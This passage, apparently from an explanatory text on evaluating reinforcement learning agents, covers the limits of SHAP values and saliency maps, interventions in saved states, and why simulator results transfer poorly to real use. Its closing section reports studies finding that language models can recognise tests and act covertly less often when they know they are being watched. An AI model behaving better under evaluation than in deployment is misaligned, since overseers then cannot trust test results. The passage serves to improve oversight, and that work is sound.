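SHAP values can't resolve this either. Suppose a second model predicts 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, and its average prediction is 0.5. On sand with the reward on the left, it predicts 1, so the two features' contributions must add up to 0.5. If the model uses the reward's position, that feature gets 0.5 and the floor gets 0. If it uses the floor, the shares are reversed. Some versions of SHAP estimate unknown features from the records. Either feature reveals the other there, so each gets 0.25. All three results come from the same traces, and two of them credit the reward's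 position, which the agent ignores.

Changing one feature in a saved state and running the agent again would give a clearer answer. For the StarCraft agent whose confidence fell around step 85, one could restore that moment, change only the aircraft's direction and recalculate the confidence. If the confidence stayed low, the aircraft's direction probably did not cause the drop.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. For example, it was widely believed that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball through a gap in the bricks, and a saliency map highlighted such a gap. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, moving the gap, the map did not highlight it in its new position. This undermines the map as evidence,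 though the agent might still aim at some gaps.

Interventions can also mislead if they change more than the experimenter intended. Moving a frog to another log also changes which cars and logs are nearby, so if the agent then hops differently, it could be responding to any of these changes.

### From the simulator to the world

Even a careful intervention in a simulator shows only how the agent behaves there. Suppose a warehouse robot has to make ten turns to complete a delivery. Each turn succeeds 95% of the time in simulation but 90% of the time on a real floor, where its wheels slip. If the turns are independent, the robot completes 60% of its deliveries in simulation but only 35% in the warehouse.

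Some measurements made in simulation transfer to the real world better than others. A policy that depends only on the current observation gives each action the same probability whenever it receives that observation, whether from a simulator or a real sensor. But transition probabilities, visit counts and rewards also depend on the environment. A robot's most likely action can be just as probable in the warehouse as in simulation, and the robot can still have far more accidents there.

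Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even a competent agent's choices can be unpredictable after such a change. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment, and that it always chooses what the model rates best. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Two different models fit all the records of blood pressure and outcomes, but they disagree about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain value:

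| Expected share of good outcomes | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment B for patients on the drug, and one with the second would choose A. The records can't show which model the system has, but they do limit the possibilities. They imply that the expected advantage of B over A, as a difference between the two shares, lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The width of this range is

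2 − P_A(z) − P_B(z),

where P_A(z) and P_B(z) are the shares of patients on each treatment whose blood pressure already had the value z that the drug produces. Both shares are 40% here, so the range is 1.2 wide. If they were 95%, it would be only 0.1 wide. Records from a simulator are likewise more informative about real use if the simulator often produces the conditions found there.

Developers can therefore vary the simulator, for example by running the robot on floors with different amounts of grip. This helps with the differences they think of and can simulate. Monitoring the same counts after release can reveal others. If only 80 of the robot's first 100 real turns succeed, the true success rate is almost certainly not 95%, because the probability of such a poor result would then be less than one in a million. But monitoring detects a problem only after it has caused failures. Monitoring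 also needs to record whether the agent achieved the intended goal, because an agent like the one in CoinRun can move skilfully while ignoring that goal.

### Agents that can tell a test from real use

An agent may also behave differently in a test if its observations reveal that it is being tested. If every test contains the same clue, the records cannot show whether the policy ignores the clue or would act differently without it.

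Some language models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models are less likely to act covertly because they are aware of being tested. Models may therefore behave better in tests than in real use.

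These findings do not automatically apply to simple game-playing agents. A Frogger agent observes nothing that indicates whether a game is a test, so its table gives the same values in both cases. But the network of a robot with a camera could respond to a simulator's unnaturally clean images even if the robot has no concept of a test, much as the agent in the corridor responded to the floor.

An overseer can check for this before the robot moves by giving its network real and simulated images of matching scenes and comparing the action probabilities. If the probabilities differ, the simulated records misrepresent the policy. More realistic simulated images could remove that clue, and inspecting the network might reveal which parts of the image it responds to. If the probabilities match, the robot could still react to a clue missing from the chosen scenes, so the overseer should repeat the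 comparison with images recorded after release.
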